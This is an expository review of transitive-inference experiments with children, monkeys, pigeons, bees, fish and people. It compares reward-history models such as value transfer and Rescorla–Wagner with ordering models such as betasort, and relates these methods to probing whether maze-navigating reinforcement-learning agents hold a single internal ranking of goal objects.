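# Testing whether trained agents hold one internal ranking: transitive-inference methods from animal research

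## The five-item task and the four explanations it is meant to separate

Transitive inference means choosing correctly between two items never compared before, based on learned comparisons that connect them. Someone who learns that Ann is taller than Beth, and Beth taller than Carol, can say that Ann is taller than Carol without seeing them side by side. Psychologists first used such problems to test children's reasoning. Since the 1970s they have given wordless versions to monkeys, pigeons, rats, fish and insects, and most of the species tested choose as if they had worked out the answer. Researchers still disagree about how the animals do this, because several quite different mechanisms, some very simple, would produce the same choice.

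The same question arises for artificial agents that learn from reward. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical small one, a neural network that moves through 8-by-8 mazes and sees each maze as an image. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Three colours and four shapes make twelve possible objects. Suppose a developer trained such an agent on pairs of objects, so that it learned to choose the red cross over the blue ring and the blue ring over the black plus. In a maze with only the red cross and the black plus, a pair it never saw in training, it will presumably head for one of them. Would that choice come from a single ranking of the objects or from something more piecemeal?

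Whether an agent holds one internal ranking affects how well an observer can predict its choices. Twelve objects make 66 pairs. If the agent holds one ranking, an observer who knows how it compares the 11 pairs of neighbours can predict the other 55. If it has merely stored 11 separate answers, the observer can't use them to predict the rest. Comparative psychologists, who study how minds differ across species, have argued over this kind of question for fifty years, and most of their experiments start from one task.

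### The task

The experimenter picks five items, such as colours, odours or abstract patterns, and privately ranks them A above B above C above D above E. The items must have no physical order of their own. If they were rods of visibly different lengths, for example, an animal could compare the lengths at test without inferring anything, as Wynne (1995) explains in *Reinforcement accounts for transitive inference performance*.

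Training uses four pairs, usually written A+B−, B+C−, C+D− and D+E−. The plus marks the item that earns food, the minus the item that earns nothing. These are the adjacent pairs, the neighbours in the series. The animal sees two items at a time and never the whole row. Some experimenters mix the four pairs together; others train one pair until the animal gets about nine in ten right, then go on to the next. Once the animal knows all four, the experimenter presents pairs it has never seen. Six such pairs exist (AC, AD, AE, BD, BE and CE), and only one of them is much use. The reason lies in what each item paid during training:

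| Item | Earns food against | Earns nothing against | Share of its training pairs in which it is the correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | none | 100% |
| B | C | A | 50% |
| C | D | B | 50% |
| D | E | C | 50% |
| E | none | D | 0% |

An animal can prefer A to C without any inference, because A was always rewarded and C only half the time. Any pair that includes E has the same problem. B and D were rewarded equally often, so an animal that simply picks the more often rewarded item should choose each equally often. B against D is therefore the standard test. It is the only inner novel pair in a five-item series, meaning an untrained pair that contains neither end item.

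Series of fewer than five items have no novel pair of inner items. With three items, the only novel pair is A against C. Allen notes in *Transitive inference in animals* that pigeons and rats trained on A+B− and B+C− will very likely pick A, a choice their reward history is enough to explain. With four items, the only inner pair is B and C, which is already a training pair. A series of five or more items has (*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)/2 inner novel pairs, where *n* is the number of items, so there is one for five items, three for six and six for seven.

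An experiment on cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, shows how badly the end items can mislead. Bonin and Bshary (2023), in *In the absence of extensive initial training, cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus fail*, trained 19 fish on coloured plates, some of which hid food. On the first test trial, all 19 chose A over E, but only 8 chose B over D, which is about chance. Testing only A against E would have produced a perfect score. By the time of the test, however, the fish were also at chance on the trained pairs BC and CD, so they may have lacked the premises rather than the ability to combine them. Four fish in a parallel study, trained by a different method, did choose B. Degrande, Amichaud and colleagues (2024), in *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task*, avoided the problem with end items. They used pairs containing an end item only as controls and tested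 inference on BD, BE and CE.

B and D are also less equal in practice than in the design. An animal that can move and choose freely soon starts avoiding the losing options, so it has fewer unrewarded experiences than the experimenter planned. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training on an olfactory* (Giurfa, Lee and Macri, 2025) raises this problem for earlier insect studies. B's reward history can therefore come to differ from D's, in which case reward alone could explain a preference for B over D.

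### From children to wasps

The British psychologist Cyril Burt introduced the problem to psychology in 1911 as a test of children's reasoning. An example is "If Tom runs faster than Jim, and Jack runs slower than Jim, who is slowest?" The Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget took success as a sign that a child had grasped certain rules of logic, which he thought happened at around seven.

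Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, suspected that younger children were failing simply because they forgot the premises. The psychologists trained children on pairs of coloured rods, showing an equal length of each rod so that the children could tell them apart only by colour, and asked which was bigger or smaller. They tested B against D only once the children had clearly memorised the four training pairs. Even four-year-olds then passed. They deliberately used five rods because, as *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains, with three a child could remember that A is always the tall one and ignore the middle rod.

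Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers adapted the task for squirrel monkeys in 1977. *Ordering and Executive Functioning as a Window on the Evolution and Development* (McGonigle and Chalmers, 2006) describes how they used tins of different colours, rewarding some monkeys for choosing the heavy tin and others for choosing the light one. They chose weight because a monkey cannot see it. The monkeys learned the pairs in series order, then in random order until they rarely went wrong. *Transitive Inference in Humans (Homo sapiens) and Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues) reports that the monkeys then chose correctly across all ten pairs about as often as four-year-old children do.

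By 2017 researchers had reported some form of transitive inference in at least 20 species, including chimpanzees, rats, pigeons, crows and fish. The effect is usually large. *Transitive inference in non-human animals* (Vasconcelos, 2008) reviewed a large set of experiments that mixed the training pairs together, and the lowest average preference for B over D in any of them was 80%. Results for insects are mixed. Paper wasps trained on colours, with an electric shock for the wrong one, preferred B. Honey bees did not. Giurfa and colleagues found the same when they harnessed the bees and delivered every odour and drop of sugar solution themselves, so that the bees' own choices could not affect their reward history. The overall tally probably makes transitive inference look somewhat more common in animals than it is, because, as Bonin and Bshary remark, researchers rarely report negative results.

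Most of these later experiments dropped the weights and kept only the food, which changes the problem. Weight is transitive, so if A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C, A must be heavier than C. But the rewarded item in one pair doesn't follow from the rewarded items in other pairs. Vasconcelos compares this to liking, where nothing follows about John and David if John likes Jessica and Jessica likes David. Strictly speaking, then, nothing in the training makes B the right answer against D. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about neural networks trained on the task, since a network that learned only the adjacent pairs would score just as well in training. A preference for B therefore shows how a learner tends to generalise. This is the natural way to interpret a preference when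 studying an agent's goals anyway, because no fact about the world makes a red cross better than a black plus.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is pair memory, in which the learner stores a separate answer for each trained pair. Such a learner can get every trained pair right and still have no basis for choosing between B and D. *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* (Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera, 2019) explains this for a standard learning algorithm. If the algorithm treats BC and CD as unrelated situations, what it learns about C in one doesn't affect how it treats C in the other, and it chooses between B and D at chance. A reliable preference for B therefore shows that the learner is using more than pair memory, which perfect scores on the trained pairs do not show.

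In the item-value explanation, each item has a single value that depends on its history of reward, and the subject favors the item with the higher value. One common rule makes the probability of choosing B over D equal to V(B) / (V(B) + V(D)), where V is an item's value. If value were just the average reward in the table above, B and D would both have a value of 0.5 and the rule would give 0.5, so the explanation needs another process that raises B's value above D's. Its defenders have proposed several, for instance that some of the value of A, which is always rewarded, transfers to B because the two are paired.

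An internal ordering represents each item's position in the whole series, rather than how often choosing it was rewarded. Allen describes it as "a retrievable unified representation of an entire ordered series", and Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera picture the items as points along a line. Faced with B and D, the animal retrieves their positions and chooses the higher-ranked item. Item values also place every item on a scale, but extra food for choosing D should raise D's value without giving the animal a reason to change D's place in the series.

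Step-by-step linking needs no scale. The learner recalls at test that B beats C and C beats D, and concludes that B beats D. It held no answer about that pair before the question came up. People can do this. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, give the example of someone who hears, in scrambled order, that Leo is taller than Max, Max than Owen and Owen than Zoe, and then has to work out how Leo compares with Zoe. They contrast this with knowing immediately that windmills are larger than toasters, though hardly anyone has compared the two. They distinguish only between reading an answer from existing ranks and stepping through the premises. Item value and internal ordering both fall into the first category, so evidence that a learner reads off ranks doesn't show whether those ranks are values or positions.

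The phrase "associative chain" causes a lot of confusion because writers use it for two different things. Sometimes it means that value passes from item to item during training, from A to B and from B to C, which is a version of item value. At other times it means that the learner remembers pairs and links them at test. The two meanings lead to different predictions for a test such as B against F in a seven-item series. If value has passed down the series, the learner makes one easy comparison, because the values of B and F are far apart. If the learner links pairs, it has to retrieve BC, CD, DE and EF. With an independent 90% chance of retrieving each pair, it retrieves all four only about 66% of the time, compared with 81% for the two pairs that link B and D. Forgetting the answer to CD after training would also break the chain of pairs, but values already in place could survive it.

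### Distance and end items

Two patterns appear so regularly in the results that every explanation has to account for them. Symbolic distance is the difference in rank between two items, so B and D are at distance 2 and B and F are at distance 4. In the distance effect, choices are more accurate or faster at larger distances. As a result, animals often make the most errors on adjacent pairs, even though these are the only pairs they have practised. In a reversed distance effect, choices become less accurate or slower as distance grows.

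The end-item effect, also called the end-anchor or terminal-item effect, is higher accuracy on pairs that include the first or last item. It also appears during training, where accuracy on the adjacent pairs is typically U-shaped when plotted in series order.

The two patterns are hard to tell apart in a five-item series, because the only pairs more than two ranks apart are AD, BE and AE, and each includes an end item. A seven-item series has novel pairs without end items at distances of 2, 3 and 4, which is a large part of why many experimenters now accept the longer training it requires.

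### Looking inside a network

With animals, the evidence is mostly which item they choose and how long they take. With a neural network, a researcher can also record and change the activity of every unit. The activity of a layer with *n* units is a list of *n* numbers, **h**, or a point in *n*-dimensional space. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights fitted to predict some quantity, such as the rank of the item on view. The weights define a direction in the space, and if the items line up along it from A to E, it is a rank direction. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher can change the activity. To erase a direction, the researcher subtracts the part of the activity that lies along it, replacing **h** with **h** − (**h**·**u**)**u**, where **u** is the direction scaled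 to length 1, and checks whether the preference for B over D disappears. To add a direction, the researcher adds some multiple of **u** while the network processes D, and checks whether the network now treats D as a higher-ranking item. Cruder interventions switch off whole components. Geerts and colleagues did this with attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the input to another, to find out which ones the network's choices depended on.

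Results can also depend on whether the comparisons are stored in the network's connections during training (in-weights knowledge) or supplied in the current input (in-context information), as when a prompt lists who is taller than whom. Geerts and colleagues trained small networks each way, using seven images and asking only about adjacent pairs. When the order stayed fixed throughout training, the network performed above chance on pairs at every distance. When each input gave a new order along with the answers to all its adjacent pairs, the network got the adjacent pairs right and beat chance on pairs with an end item, but failed on new pairs of inner items, much as the cleaner wrasse did. Networks succeeded on those inner pairs when the training questions also included non-adjacent pairs, or when they were trained instead on linear regression problems, in which they had to work out from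 examples in the input which weighted sum turns one set of numbers into another. An agent's goals can likewise come from past reward or from an instruction in its prompt, and a result obtained with one kind of goal may not hold for the other.

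## The case that reward history alone orders the items

Defenders of the reward-based account point out that B and D are equal only in the experimenter's plan. In practice, the pairings an animal sees, the choices it makes and the food it gets can each make B worth more than D. These defenders accept that animals choose B, but they attribute the choice to ordinary conditioning, in which food strengthens a response and its absence weakens it. Vasconcelos, after reviewing the field, called transitive inference in animals "a property of reinforcement history rather than of inferential processes".

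### Value from a neighbour

In 1991 von Fersen, Delius and colleagues proposed value transfer to explain why their pigeons preferred B. The idea is that an unrewarded item gains a share of the value of the rewarded item beside it. B earns nothing against A, but it appears next to A, which always pays, and some of A's value rubs off. D appears next to C, which pays only half the time, so D gains less. In the form that Vasconcelos gives, the total value of an item is

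V(item) = R(item) + *a* × V(the item ranked just above it)

where R is the value the item earns directly and *a*, the share that transfers, lies between 0 and 0.5. Suppose R is 1 for an item that always pays, 0.5 for one that pays in half its pairs and 0 for one that never pays, and that *a* is 0.2:

| Item | Direct value | Transferred value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.70 |
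| C | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128 | 0.628 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 × 0.628 = 0.126 | 0.126 |

B ends up with a higher value than D. The values of the end items, A and E, are also far from the rest, and the gap between two items' values grows with their separation in rank. If accuracy depends on that gap, animals should do best on pairs that include A or E, and they should show a distance effect, doing better on pairs that are further apart in rank. A different share would change the sizes of the gaps but not the order.

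The gap between B and D is only 0.072, though. If an animal chose in simple proportion to value, it would pick B just 53% of the time, far less often than most animals do. So the theory needs a choice rule that magnifies small differences. It also has a problem with longer series, because each gap between inner neighbours is only *a* times the gap above it. In a seven-item series with a share of 0.2, the gap between D and F is 25 times smaller than the gap between B and D. Von Fersen's four pigeons still averaged 82% correct on the inner novel pairs of such a series. (They did do better on pairs nearer the top, which is the direction the theory predicts.)

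Value transfer seems to be real. Allen describes an experiment by Zentall and Sherburne, who trained pigeons on two separate pairs. In one pair, the pigeons always got food for choosing A and never for choosing B. In the other, they got food half the time for choosing C and never for choosing D. The pigeons preferred B to D, even though neither choice had ever produced food and the pairs formed no series from which to infer an order.

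Value transfer may not explain the five-item result. Vasconcelos reports that Weaver, Steirn and Zentall halved A's reward, so that B and D both had a half-rewarded partner. The theory predicts that the preference for B would then vanish, but it persisted. The theory also fits poorly when pigeons learn one pair at a time. While a pigeon is learning B+C−, choosing B is rewarded every time, as choosing A was, and B also has the value transferred from A. Applied phase by phase, the formula would therefore rank the whole series in reverse order.

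### Learning from one's own mistakes

Wynne got rid of the transfer and asked what standard learning rules would do with the same training. The simplest comes from Bush and Mosteller, who published it in 1955 as a general model of learning. The value of an item changes only when the animal chooses that item:

- after food, V becomes V + β₁(1 − V)
- after no food, V becomes V − β₂V

Here β₁ and β₂ are learning rates between 0 and 1. Food raises an item's value by a fixed fraction of the distance to the maximum of 1, and getting no food lowers it by a fixed fraction of its current value.

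This is enough to put B above D because the animal makes more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Suppose a pigeon has 100 trials with each pair and gets 5 wrong on AB, 15 on BC, 25 on CD and 5 on DE. It has chosen B 90 times and found food on 85 of them, and it has chosen D 120 times and found food on 95. If the two learning rates are equal and the pigeon keeps making errors at these rates, gains and losses balance when an item's value equals the fraction of its choices that led to food. That fraction is 0.94 for B, 0.83 for C and 0.79 for D, with A at 1 and E at 0.

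B benefits here because the pigeon quickly learns to pick A over B, and so rarely picks B when B is unrewarded. No value passes from A to B. C benefits less because the pigeon picks B over C less reliably, and so on down the series. Delius and Siemann made the point even more simply. They divided each item's rewarded choices by its unrewarded ones, and these ratios accounted for von Fersen's results without any value transfer.

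Wynne then ran several learning rules through the same sequence of 27,000 trials that von Fersen's pigeons had received. The pigeons had learned five items, then seven, and had finally learned that the bottom item of the seven beat the top one. That last pair closes the series into a circle, in which no ranking can get every pair right. Wynne also simulated an experiment by Steirn, Weaver and Zentall, whose pigeons learned one pair at a time, either from the top of the series down or from the bottom up. The rules did as follows:

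| What the pigeons did | Bush–Mosteller | Rescorla–Wagner | Configural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose B over D after training from the top down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chose B over D after training from the bottom up | No, chance | Yes | Yes |
| Learned the middle pairs of a seven-item series | Too weakly | About chance | Closer to the pigeons |
| Stayed above chance on the trained pairs of the circle | No | No | Yes |

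The Bush–Mosteller model fails when training runs from the bottom up. To match the results of mixed training, Wynne had to make the effect of nonreward fifty times as strong as that of reward (rates of 0.05 and 0.001), so nearly all the learning consisted of lowering values. This produces the correct ranking when training runs from the top down, because B loses a little value against A, then C loses value against B until it ranks lower, and so on. When training runs from the bottom up, E loses value first, D drops to about the level of E, and C and B follow, until every item except A has an equally low value. But Steirn's pigeons preferred B on 82% to 90% of trials whichever way the training ran.

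The Rescorla–Wagner rule, from 1972, adds competition between cues. V(X) becomes V(X) + β(1 − [V(X) + V(Z)]) after food and V(X) − β[V(X) + V(Z)] after no food. Z is whatever is present regardless of which item the animal chooses, such as the test box and any features the items share. If Z already predicts food, a rewarded choice adds less to the item's value. The rule now uses one learning rate for both outcomes, and with the same settings it predicts a preference for B in both training orders.

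Wynne also needed a steeper choice rule. It starts from the ratio *r* = V(B) / (V(B) + V(D)), with V(Z) added to each value, and sets the probability of choosing B to 1 / (1 + e^(−α(2*r* − 1))). His best-fitting α was 11. For the pigeon above, ignoring Z, a ratio of 0.54 then gives a 72% preference for B.

No single set of item values can solve the circle, so Wynne's configural model gives each item an extra value for each pair it appears in. For example, "B beside C" gains value separately from "B beside A". A weight, γ, controls how much the extra values count. At zero the model is Rescorla–Wagner, and at very high settings it can learn any set of pairs but can't solve a novel pair. A novel pair has no extra values, so item values alone decide between B and D. With γ at 0.10, the model matched the pigeons' performance on the circle and still predicted a preference for B of over 70% after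 either order of training.

Siemann and Delius built a similar model in which one parameter divides the learning between items and pairs. Vasconcelos sees an advantage in such models because they can account for animals that learn every trained pair but still fail on B against D. This flexibility is also a weakness, because B against D is a weak test of a model that can produce either result by changing one parameter.

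Even so, these rules have two strengths. Nobody designed them for transitive inference, and they predict an exact level of choice on every trial from the actual training sequence. Wynne challenges those who think animals arrange items along a mental line to be equally explicit about how the animal builds the line and what happens when the series closes ("Can a mental line become a mental circle?"). He also allows that a mental line might consist of ordered values, in which case the two camps are partly describing the same thing.

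### Bees, pigeons and people

If B's advantage comes from the animal's own mistakes, it should disappear when the animal has no choices to make. Giurfa and colleagues found roughly this in harnessed honey bees. They trained 211 bees in five groups, presenting one odour at a time over 48 trials. Sugar came just after a rewarded odour and just before an "unrewarded" one, which teaches a bee not to expect sugar after the unrewarded odour. In every group, the bees extended their tongues most to the odour that had always been followed by sugar, and responded about equally to B and D.

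The bees' final training pair also affected their responses. Bees that finished with B+C− responded less to C, and those that finished with C as the rewarded odour responded more to it. Reward rules would produce this difference because each update partly overwrites the earlier ones. C's place in the series was the same throughout, so its place alone would not explain the difference.

Giurfa and colleagues also take the result as evidence against value transfer. That seems too strong, because B never appeared beside A in their procedure and so had little opportunity to gain value from it. An earlier experiment with free-flying bees is harder to reconcile with the reward account. B had a better ratio of rewarded to unrewarded choices than D, yet the bees showed no preference. But as Vasconcelos notes, those bees had not learned the training pairs, which makes their lack of preference hard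 to interpret.

Pigeons' choices are harder for the reward account to explain when rewards are unreliable. In *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons*, Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2023) trained seven pigeons on the usual four pairs, but rewarded choices of the better item 80% of the time and choices of the worse one 20% of the time. The items kept the same order, but the pigeons chose B over D only 54% of the time, and 50% after extra training on C and D.

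Most of the birds had never learned that C was better than D. One pigeon chose D on all 1,411 of its CD trials before the first test, so it never discovered that C brought a reward four times as often. D brought a reward occasionally, which was presumably enough to keep the bird from trying C. The failure is therefore weak evidence about inference, because the birds lacked one of the premises.

But the reward account works without that premise, as long as B was rewarded at a higher rate than D. At the programmed odds, this pigeon was rewarded on about two-thirds of its choices of B and one-third of its choices of D. All seven birds had better reward ratios for B, yet as a group they showed no preference. The two that learned to choose C over D preferred B on the first test but not on the second. Camarena and colleagues conclude that neither reward strength nor an ordering is enough to explain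 the whole pattern.

*Probabilistic reinforcement precludes transitive inference* (Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with reward odds of 70% and 30%. Five pigeons chose B on 64% of trials in the first test and 70% in the second, neither reliably above chance. "Precludes" is too strong. The rank statistic for the second test implies that four of the five birds favoured B, and with only five birds, even a unanimous result could not have passed the usual 5% threshold on that rank test.

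People can describe what they know, so researchers can ask whether they need to be aware of the order to choose correctly. In *When logic fails* (2005), participants learned the five adjacent pairs of a six-item series under conditions that kept them from noticing the hierarchy. They reliably chose B over E but performed at chance on B against D and C against E. In an earlier experiment by Van Elzakker and colleagues, rats showed a similar pattern, choosing correctly 85% of the time on BE and 55% on BD. Someone reasoning from the premises should find BD at least as easy as BE, because it takes fewer steps.

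The pattern fits an account based on reward strengths only if that account has a real drop in value from D to E. Value transfer with a share of 0.2 makes the gap between B and E only about 3% larger than the gap between B and D, so it doesn't explain why people would solve one pair and fail the other.

Other experiments did find a preference for B over D without awareness. Vasconcelos describes one by Greene and colleagues in which people who had learned by trial and error preferred B, and their success was unrelated to whether they had noticed the hierarchy. In another, the sedative midazolam badly impaired people's recall but improved their transitive choices. These results are evidence that people can choose B without deliberate reasoning. They are weaker evidence against an internal ordering, since people could hold one without being able to report it.

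### Updating only the winner

The rules so far change an item's value when the learner chooses it. But people who hear that A beat B can learn about both items. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* (Ciranka, Linde-Domingo and colleagues, 2022) examines how people divide the credit between the two items. In four experiments, 145 people chose between pictures from a hidden order of eight, A to H. They got feedback on every pair in one experiment and only on adjacent pairs in the other three, which included 128 of the participants.

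In the basic model, feedback moves the value of the winner, Q(W), towards 1 and the value of the loser, Q(L), towards −1. With feedback only on neighbours, this teaches the model almost nothing about the middle of the series, because every inner item wins and loses equally often. So Ciranka and colleagues made expected results count for less. They define *d* = η[Q(W) − Q(L)], where η sets how much the existing gap matters, and update the values as follows:

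- Q(W) becomes Q(W) + α⁺[1 − *d* − Q(W)]
- Q(L) becomes Q(L) + α⁻[−1 + *d* − Q(L)]

If the winner was already well ahead, *d* is large and the result changes little. An upset changes a lot.

The best learner treats winners and losers alike when it gets feedback on every pair. But when simulated learners got feedback only on neighbouring items, they did best if they updated the winner and ignored the loser, or the reverse.

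Working out where the values settle shows why. Ciranka and colleagues set η to 8 in their simulations. If only winners change and all values start at 0, H never wins and stays at 0. G beats H and stops rising at 1/9, or about 0.11. F, E, D, C, B and A settle at about 0.21, 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.56. If winners and losers change equally, wins raise each inner item's value and losses lower it, and the middle of the series bunches together. The gap between D and E is then about 0.04, compared with 0.08 when the learner ignores losers. Ignoring losers, however, crowds the values together towards the top.

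People seem to learn this way. When they received feedback only on neighbouring items, they were right on about 70% of the pairs without feedback, including in two experiments where the feedback was misleading about a fifth of the time. Unreliable outcomes therefore don't rule out transitive inference in general, whatever their effect on the pigeons. Of the 128 participants, 64 updated almost only the winning items and 15 almost only the losing ones. Early in training, participants also did better on low-ranked pairs than on high-ranked ones, as expected from the crowding at the top.

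The model fitted their choices better than value transfer did, even after Ciranka and colleagues gave value transfer separate rates for winners and losers. In two of the three experiments, the best version of the model clearly included some memory for the trained pairs. The fit got worse when the model linked those memories to infer the answers for novel pairs.

This is good evidence that one number per item can support transitive choices in people, but weaker evidence that the number is a reward value. The participants were learning which picture ranked higher, and the equations include wins and losses but not the amount earned, so doubling the payment for choosing D would not change them.

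### Eighty baboons

Researchers have mostly tested these rules on series of five to eight items, and Allen doubts that the rules extend to the social hierarchies for which animals might need transitive inference. A baboon troop can have 80 or more members in a single dominance order. Eighty animals form 3,160 pairs and, because two animals can gang up on a third, 82,160 relevant trios. Monkeys learn such hierarchies quickly and adjust when two animals swap ranks. Pigeons are far slower, and Wynne reports that they needed over 5,000 trials in one experiment and over 17,000 in another to learn five items from mixed pairs.

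The number of pairs is probably the weaker part of this objection, because a learner with one value per item stores only 80 numbers, however many pairs the items form. Keeping those numbers apart is harder, because with value transfer and a share of 0.2, the gap between neighbours shrinks to less than a ten-millionth by the tenth step down from B.

The speed of some learning is also hard to explain by reward history alone. Allen describes hens that watched a stranger defeat a hen that dominated them. After seeing this one fight, which earned them no reward, they never attacked the stranger and submitted at once if it attacked them. A rule like the one Ciranka and colleagues propose could explain this if a hen raised the stranger's value enough after its win, but her values would then record who had beaten whom rather than her own rewards.

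Vasconcelos grants that large hierarchies are difficult for reward-based models. He replies that the other accounts face similar difficulties, and that animals may use some index of a rival's fitness without inferring anything. Until someone shows otherwise, he would apply Lloyd Morgan's canon, the rule that psychologists should prefer a simpler mechanism where it explains the behaviour. Supporters of a mental line presumably think that experience of reward builds it, and he asks why the explanation should go beyond that experience.

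Allen sees no reason to treat reward learning as the default explanation. Engineers know how to build a machine that stores an ordered list, so an ordering is no more mysterious than an association, and one animal could use both. He has a point, because parsimony can settle a choice between two accounts only while they predict the same behaviour equally well. In the standard task they often do, because the higher-ranked items usually have the better record of reward. The accounts make different predictions when an experimenter gives D the better record, and in that case the reward rules have already failed to predict what crows and pigeons do.

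## The case that animals place items in an internal ordering

The main alternative to the reward-history explanation is that an animal learns each item's place in an order. Herbert Terrace, Greg Jensen and Vincent Ferrera of Columbia University have argued for this from experiments on rhesus monkeys, as have Regina Paxton Gazes and Robert Hampton from work with monkeys at Emory University. In their view, the animal treats food, or the lack of it, as evidence about whether its internal order is right, and food doesn't itself make an item more attractive. If so, one trial could change where the animal places items that weren't shown in that trial, and the animal could use the same order in a task with different rules.

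In 1995, Wynne complained that nobody had turned the view that animals place items in an internal ordering into equations. Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues did so in *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* (2015), with a model called betasort.

### How betasort works

Betasort gives every item an uncertain position on a line from 0 to 1. Two running counts determine the position. U is the evidence that the item belongs near the top, and L is the evidence that it belongs near the bottom. The best estimate of the position is U / (U + L). An item with U = 7 and L = 3 sits at 0.7. With U = 70 and L = 30 it sits in the same place, but the model is far surer of it. (The name comes from the beta distribution, the curve that describes this uncertainty.)

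Each trial has four steps:

1. **Choice.** The model draws a random number from each visible item's curve, a beta distribution with parameters U + 1 and L + 1, and picks the item with the larger number. On a small share of trials it simply guesses.
2. **Forgetting.** It multiplies all the counts by a fraction such as 0.9. The positions stay put but become less certain. Forgetting is faster when the model has been making many mistakes.
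3. **Feedback on the visible items.** After a correct choice, both items keep their positions and become more certain. After a mistake, the chosen item gains 1 in L and the other gains 1 in U, which moves them apart.
4. **Feedback on the items not shown.** After a correct choice, these also become more certain. After a mistake, items above the pair gain 1 in U, items below it gain 1 in L, and items between the two become more certain where they are.

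Suppose that the counts for each of five items add up to 10 after forgetting, and that the model then wrongly picks C over B:

| Item | Shown? | Position before | Change | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.90 | U + 1 | 0.91 |
| B | Yes | 0.70 | U + 1 | 0.73 |
| C | Yes | 0.50 | L + 1 | 0.45 |
| D | No | 0.30 | L + 1 | 0.27 |
| E | No | 0.10 | L + 1 | 0.09 |

A reward rule would have changed at most B and C. Jensen and colleagues call the changes to A, D and E implicit updating. With the positions in the "before" column and guesses excluded, the model would choose B over C 81% of the time and B over D 96% of the time, so it also produces a distance effect.

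Implicit updating also separates B from D. Suppose the items are already in roughly the right order and the model makes the same number of mistakes on each of the four training pairs. Mistakes on BC, CD and DE all push B up, and only mistakes on AB push it down. D goes up after mistakes on DE and down after mistakes on the other three pairs. B therefore settles near 0.75 and D near 0.25, although each was the correct choice in half of its training pairs. Those values match the share of pairs in which each would be correct if it were paired with every other item, including the items it was never paired with in training.

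When a learner with item values gets food for choosing D over E, D's value rises, but in betasort the same food confirms that D belongs near the bottom of the list. Under betasort, extra practice on the last pair should therefore do little harm to the order, and Jensen and colleagues found in 2017 that it didn't disrupt monkeys' later learning.

### Betasort against the reward models

The 2015 team tested the model with three monkeys, which learned a new list of seven pictures in each session. The monkeys saw only adjacent pairs for 240 trials and then all 21 pairs. During training, they were barely above chance on the inner adjacent pairs. Yet as soon as the novel inner pairs appeared, they chose correctly more often than chance, and they did better when the two pictures were further apart in the list.

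The researchers fitted three models to the monkeys' choices: betasort, betaQ (betasort without implicit updating) and Q-learning, a standard reward rule. Q-learning here gave each picture one value and moved it towards 1 when the picture was the right answer and towards 0 when it was the wrong one. It stayed at exactly 50% on all inner pairs until it had practised the non-adjacent ones. BetaQ showed a weak distance effect but didn't get above 60% on the novel inner pairs at the start of testing. Betasort came closest to the monkeys. Its predictions for the start of testing differed significantly from their choices on 5 of the 21 pairs, compared with 6 for betaQ and 9 for Q-learning. For 19 students who did a shorter version, the counts were 9, 12 and 13.

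Betasort also has clear faults. It overestimated the monkeys' accuracy on adjacent pairs during training and underestimated the students', probably because the students also memorised those pairs. In later simulations, Jensen and colleagues found that it showed no clear end-item effect at the start of testing and that, unlike animals, it did worse on pairs with an end item by the end. The monkeys had also practised similar lists for over six months, with all pairs included, so they may have expected each new set of pictures to have an order.

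A bigger problem is that Q-learning is easy to outperform. The reward rules that Wynne and others proposed can put B above D, and they fit pigeons quite well. Lazareva, Paxton Gazes and colleagues (2020) tested these rules more fairly in *Associative models fail to characterize transitive inference performance in rhesus monkeys*. They fitted Wynne's model and the Siemann–Delius model to 12 monkeys, using the exact sequence of trials each monkey had received, and then predicted its choices on novel pairs from a seven-item list. The Siemann–Delius model, usually the better of the two, predicted that the monkeys would score below chance on the inner novel pairs, but they scored well above chance. A choice rule that magnifies differences in value made the reward account fit pigeons, but it would make this prediction worse.

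That is good evidence against these two reward models in monkeys. Neither comparison included a rule like the one Ciranka and colleagues later fitted to people, which mainly updates the winning items and gives more weight to surprising results. One number per item therefore remains a possible explanation, even if ordinary reward learning doesn't produce that number.

### Carrying an order into another task

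If a monkey knows an order, it should be able to use it in tasks other than choosing between two items. Jensen, Altschul and colleagues (2013) tested this with three monkeys and two tasks in *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*. In the sequence task, five pictures appeared together on a touchscreen, and the monkey had to touch all five in the right order to get one food pellet. The pictures changed places on every trial, so the monkey couldn't learn a fixed movement. In the pair task, the monkey saw two pictures and got food for touching the one that came earlier in the order.

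The monkeys first did 160 trials of the sequence task with the pictures A, C, E, G and I. The next day they did the pair task with a nine-picture list in which four new pictures, B, D, F and H, filled the gaps. They did this with 16 lists. On pairs of familiar pictures, their accuracy was close to its final level from the first trial and was higher for pairs further apart in the list. On pairs of new pictures, they improved gradually.

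Transfer also worked in the other direction. The monkeys did 120 trials of the pair task with five pictures, then 40 trials of the sequence task with the same pictures the next day. Over about 25 lists, they did better from the start than with unfamiliar pictures and learned about twice as fast.

The reward account does not easily explain this result. In the sequence task, no picture earned food by itself, and the last one was most closely linked to food because the pellet came right after it. The pair task then rewarded the monkeys for choosing the earlier picture, so if they had carried over each picture's closeness to food, they should have tended to choose the wrong one. They could have carried over something quite simple, such as how early to touch each picture, but that is already information about order.

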